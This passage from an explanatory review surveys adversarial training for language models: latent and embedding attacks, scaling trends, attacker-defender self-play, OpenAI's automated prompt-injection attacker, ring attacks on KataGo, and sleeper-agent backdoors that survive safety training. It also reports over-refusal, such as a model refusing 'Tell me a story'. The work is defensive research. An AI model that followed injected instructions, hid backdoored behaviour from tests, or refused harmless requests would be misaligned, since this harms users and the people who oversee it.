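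They attacked four layers at once, each with its own budget. They hoped that attacking activations would reach the mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour more directly than attacking embeddings, because activations represent more abstract features. Their results support this idea but, as they acknowledge, do not confirm it.

### Cost, refusals and usefulness

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the approaches on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The first row shows ordinary refusal training, which uses no attacks. The last column shows how many harmless requests the model answered when they resembled the harmful ones in style.

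| What the attack changes | Training compute | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 93.6 ± 3.5% |
| Text (R2D2) | 6,558 | 93.8 ± 2.1% |
| Embeddings | 9 | 94.4 ± 2.8% |
| Embeddings and activations | 9 | 96.2 ± 1.6% |

The original model answered 97.6%. The differences between the four methods' results are within the uncertainty, but the methods differ enormously in how much computation they use. The combined method also did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure of robustness and general ability.

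Six kinds of attack succeeded an average of 19.6% of the time against the original version of the newer Llama 3, which has 8 billion parameters. Refusal training lowered this to 6.0%, and the combined method to 1.8%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The language model that graded the answers sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the true rates may be lower. However, Sheshadri and colleagues got past the Llama 3 model's safeguards by hand.

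Xhonneux and colleagues found a more serious side effect in a published R2D2 model, which refused requests as innocent as "Tell me a story". Its training data contained many harmful requests phrased as commands, and it had apparently learned to refuse that phrasing. Common benchmarks did not reveal this because they leave out the chat formatting. Training that searches for adversarial text does not always have this effect, since the R2D2 version of Llama 2 answered most harmless requests.

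Xhonneux and colleagues found that training models against embedding attacks, which no one can type, also made them more robust to text attacks, while the same training without attacks did not. The loss under embedding attacks correlated almost perfectly with the loss under text attacks (r = 0.99). But the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that there were only four models, so the correlation is weak evidence for a general rule.

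The best model, a CAPO version of Phi-3-mini, resisted every attack in the main tests. Those tests used only 40 harmful requests, so the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 7%. One kind of attack still often succeeded against the CAT versions of Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B. Larger embedding budgets made models more robust but lowered their MMLU scores, and the most robust models were useless. Using one attack step instead of ten made this trade-off only slightly worse.

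Later work has tried to explain why the substitution works. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses it using a simplified theory of how models learn from examples in their prompts. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence by Fu and others that training against added text of one length can protect against added text that is quadratically longer. If this holds, training against short additions, which take less compute to generate, may be enough. *MixAT* (2025) instead combines text and embedding attacks, using about as much compute as embedding attacks alone.

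### Does scale help the defender?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied how robustness changes with model size in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned language models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks including detecting spam and judging whether a film review is positive. Each input has a correct answer, so success is easy to measure. The attacks add text that leaves the correct answer unchanged.

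Without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. For film reviews, the attack's success rate fell from almost 100% on the smallest model in one family to below 20% on the largest. For spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which tests chat models with up to 7 billion parameters, likewise finds that larger models take more resources to attack but are not necessarily more robust.

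Adversarial training helped at every model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more examples, added them to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. After five rounds, attack success rates on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought them below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same robustness, but more computation, because each example takes longer to process.

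The gains carried over to a weaker attack for models of every size. When the attack text was placed 90% of the way through the input instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When it was placed at the beginning, no model reliably resisted it.

Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate as the defender trained for longer. On a logarithmic plot of the attacker's computation against the defender's, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains if both sides double their computation. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's computation would multiply the computation the attacker needs by only about 1.4.

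The curves for larger models also started higher, so attacking them took more compute after the same relative amount of training. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if both model size and training keep growing. They extrapolate from one attack method and classifiers with up to 12 billion parameters. The study found its training attacks by searching over text, and training with embedding or latent attacks, which need much less compute, might change the slope.

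### Training an attacker and a defender together

Another way to find worst-case prompts is to train a second language model as the attacker. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for prompts that cause harmful answers and the defender for responding safely. The attacker's weights carry over between training steps, like those of a GAN's discriminator, so the two models can in principle also cycle without converging.

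*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses one model as both attacker and defender and compares this self-play with training only one side. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept succeeding, but only about 60% of its rewritten requests stayed faithful to the originals. A defender trained against fixed attacks quickly became almost perfect on them but failed to generalize to other tests. The self-play defender improved more slowly but ended up more robust overall.

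Refusal of harmless requests was again a problem. One version of Llama 3.1 answered only 52.8% of them after self-play. Letting the players reason privately before responding raised this to 93.6% without making the model less safe. Not every family of models needed the private reasoning.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues against using one set of weights for both roles. Training the shared model to refuse harmful requests may also teach it to refuse to write attacks, which would end the search for new ones. The paper trains separate models and treats the game as non-zero-sum, because the two sides' goals are not exact opposites. A defender that refuses everything would stop every attack, but nobody would use it. *MAGIC* (2026) also separates the two models, and reports that its attacker finds new combinations of strategies beyond human-written templates. The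 self-play results show that shared weights can work, so the case for separation depends on how much it increases the variety of attacks.

Developers have started to use learned attackers on products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one used against a browser agent that reads web pages and clicks on the user's behalf. The threat is prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions in a web page or email as if they came from the user. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, prioritizing attacks that still succeed.

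OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), and it describes its safety training as one of several layers of protection. Both the training and the company's confidence in it depend on which attacks the automated attacker finds.

### Go as a test with a clear score

The board game Go avoids many of the difficulties of text. Its rules determine which moves are legal, every game has a clear result, and the game is zero-sum. The best programs also play far better than people, so their failures are unlikely to come from a lack of general ability.

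Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, running at superhuman settings. The opponent loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo fails to detect. Human experts can learn the same method, and it also works on other strong programs. More computation does not remove the weakness, as the opponent still won games when KataGo made 10 million search steps, called visits, per move.

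KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training. From December 2022, a small share of the games KataGo played against itself, at first 0.08%, started from positions based on the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the retrained program and two other defences. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the vulnerability came from the type of network.

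Each defence faced attackers trained specifically against it. All of them except the second in the table used versions of the ring attack.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (new type of attack) | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
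| After nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining helped. The December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to the original attacker, and the separately trained attacker rarely won once the nine-round program searched more deeply. But the last attacker in the series had used only 26% as much computation as the program it attacked, and the separately trained one had used less than 5%. Each new version of the ring looked much like the last to a person, yet the retrained programs kept failing to recognize it.

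The transformer lost too, so the type of network is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spot may never exploit it. They also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, which suggests training on a much larger collection of attacks. However, finding the attacks in the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

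### Behaviour that the attack never triggers

Adversarial training corrects only the behaviour that its search brings out. A backdoor is an extreme case because the planted behaviour appears only when the prompt contains its trigger. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Hubinger and others built a "sleeper agent" in 2024, a model whose backdoor made it behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training often failed to remove the backdoor and could strengthen it.

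Training can hide a backdoor in this way if the attacks never include the real trigger. The model can then lower its loss by behaving well on all inputs similar to the trigger while still responding to the trigger itself. It would pass the same tests as a model without a backdoor. Hubinger and others planted the behaviour, so their result shows that it can survive training, but not how often ordinary training produces hidden behaviour.

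Latent attacks can produce a backdoor's harmful behaviour without the trigger by changing the model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on five models in which another research group had planted backdoors. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. With the trigger present, one of the five models scored −12.90 before training, −8.71 after ordinary preference training and 2.66 after the same training with latent attacks. Another scored −4.59, −4.34 and 0.00. Adding latent attacks to preference training lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point.

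Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that latent adversarial training solves the sleeper-agent problem, but they did not test it on the models of Hubinger and others. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and developers using the method must know roughly what the harmful behaviour is, though not what triggers it. In a related experiment, they trained models to forget hazardous knowledge. A small amount of further training restored 74.7% of the lost performance on average, and still restored 59.9% when the training to forget had used latent attacks.
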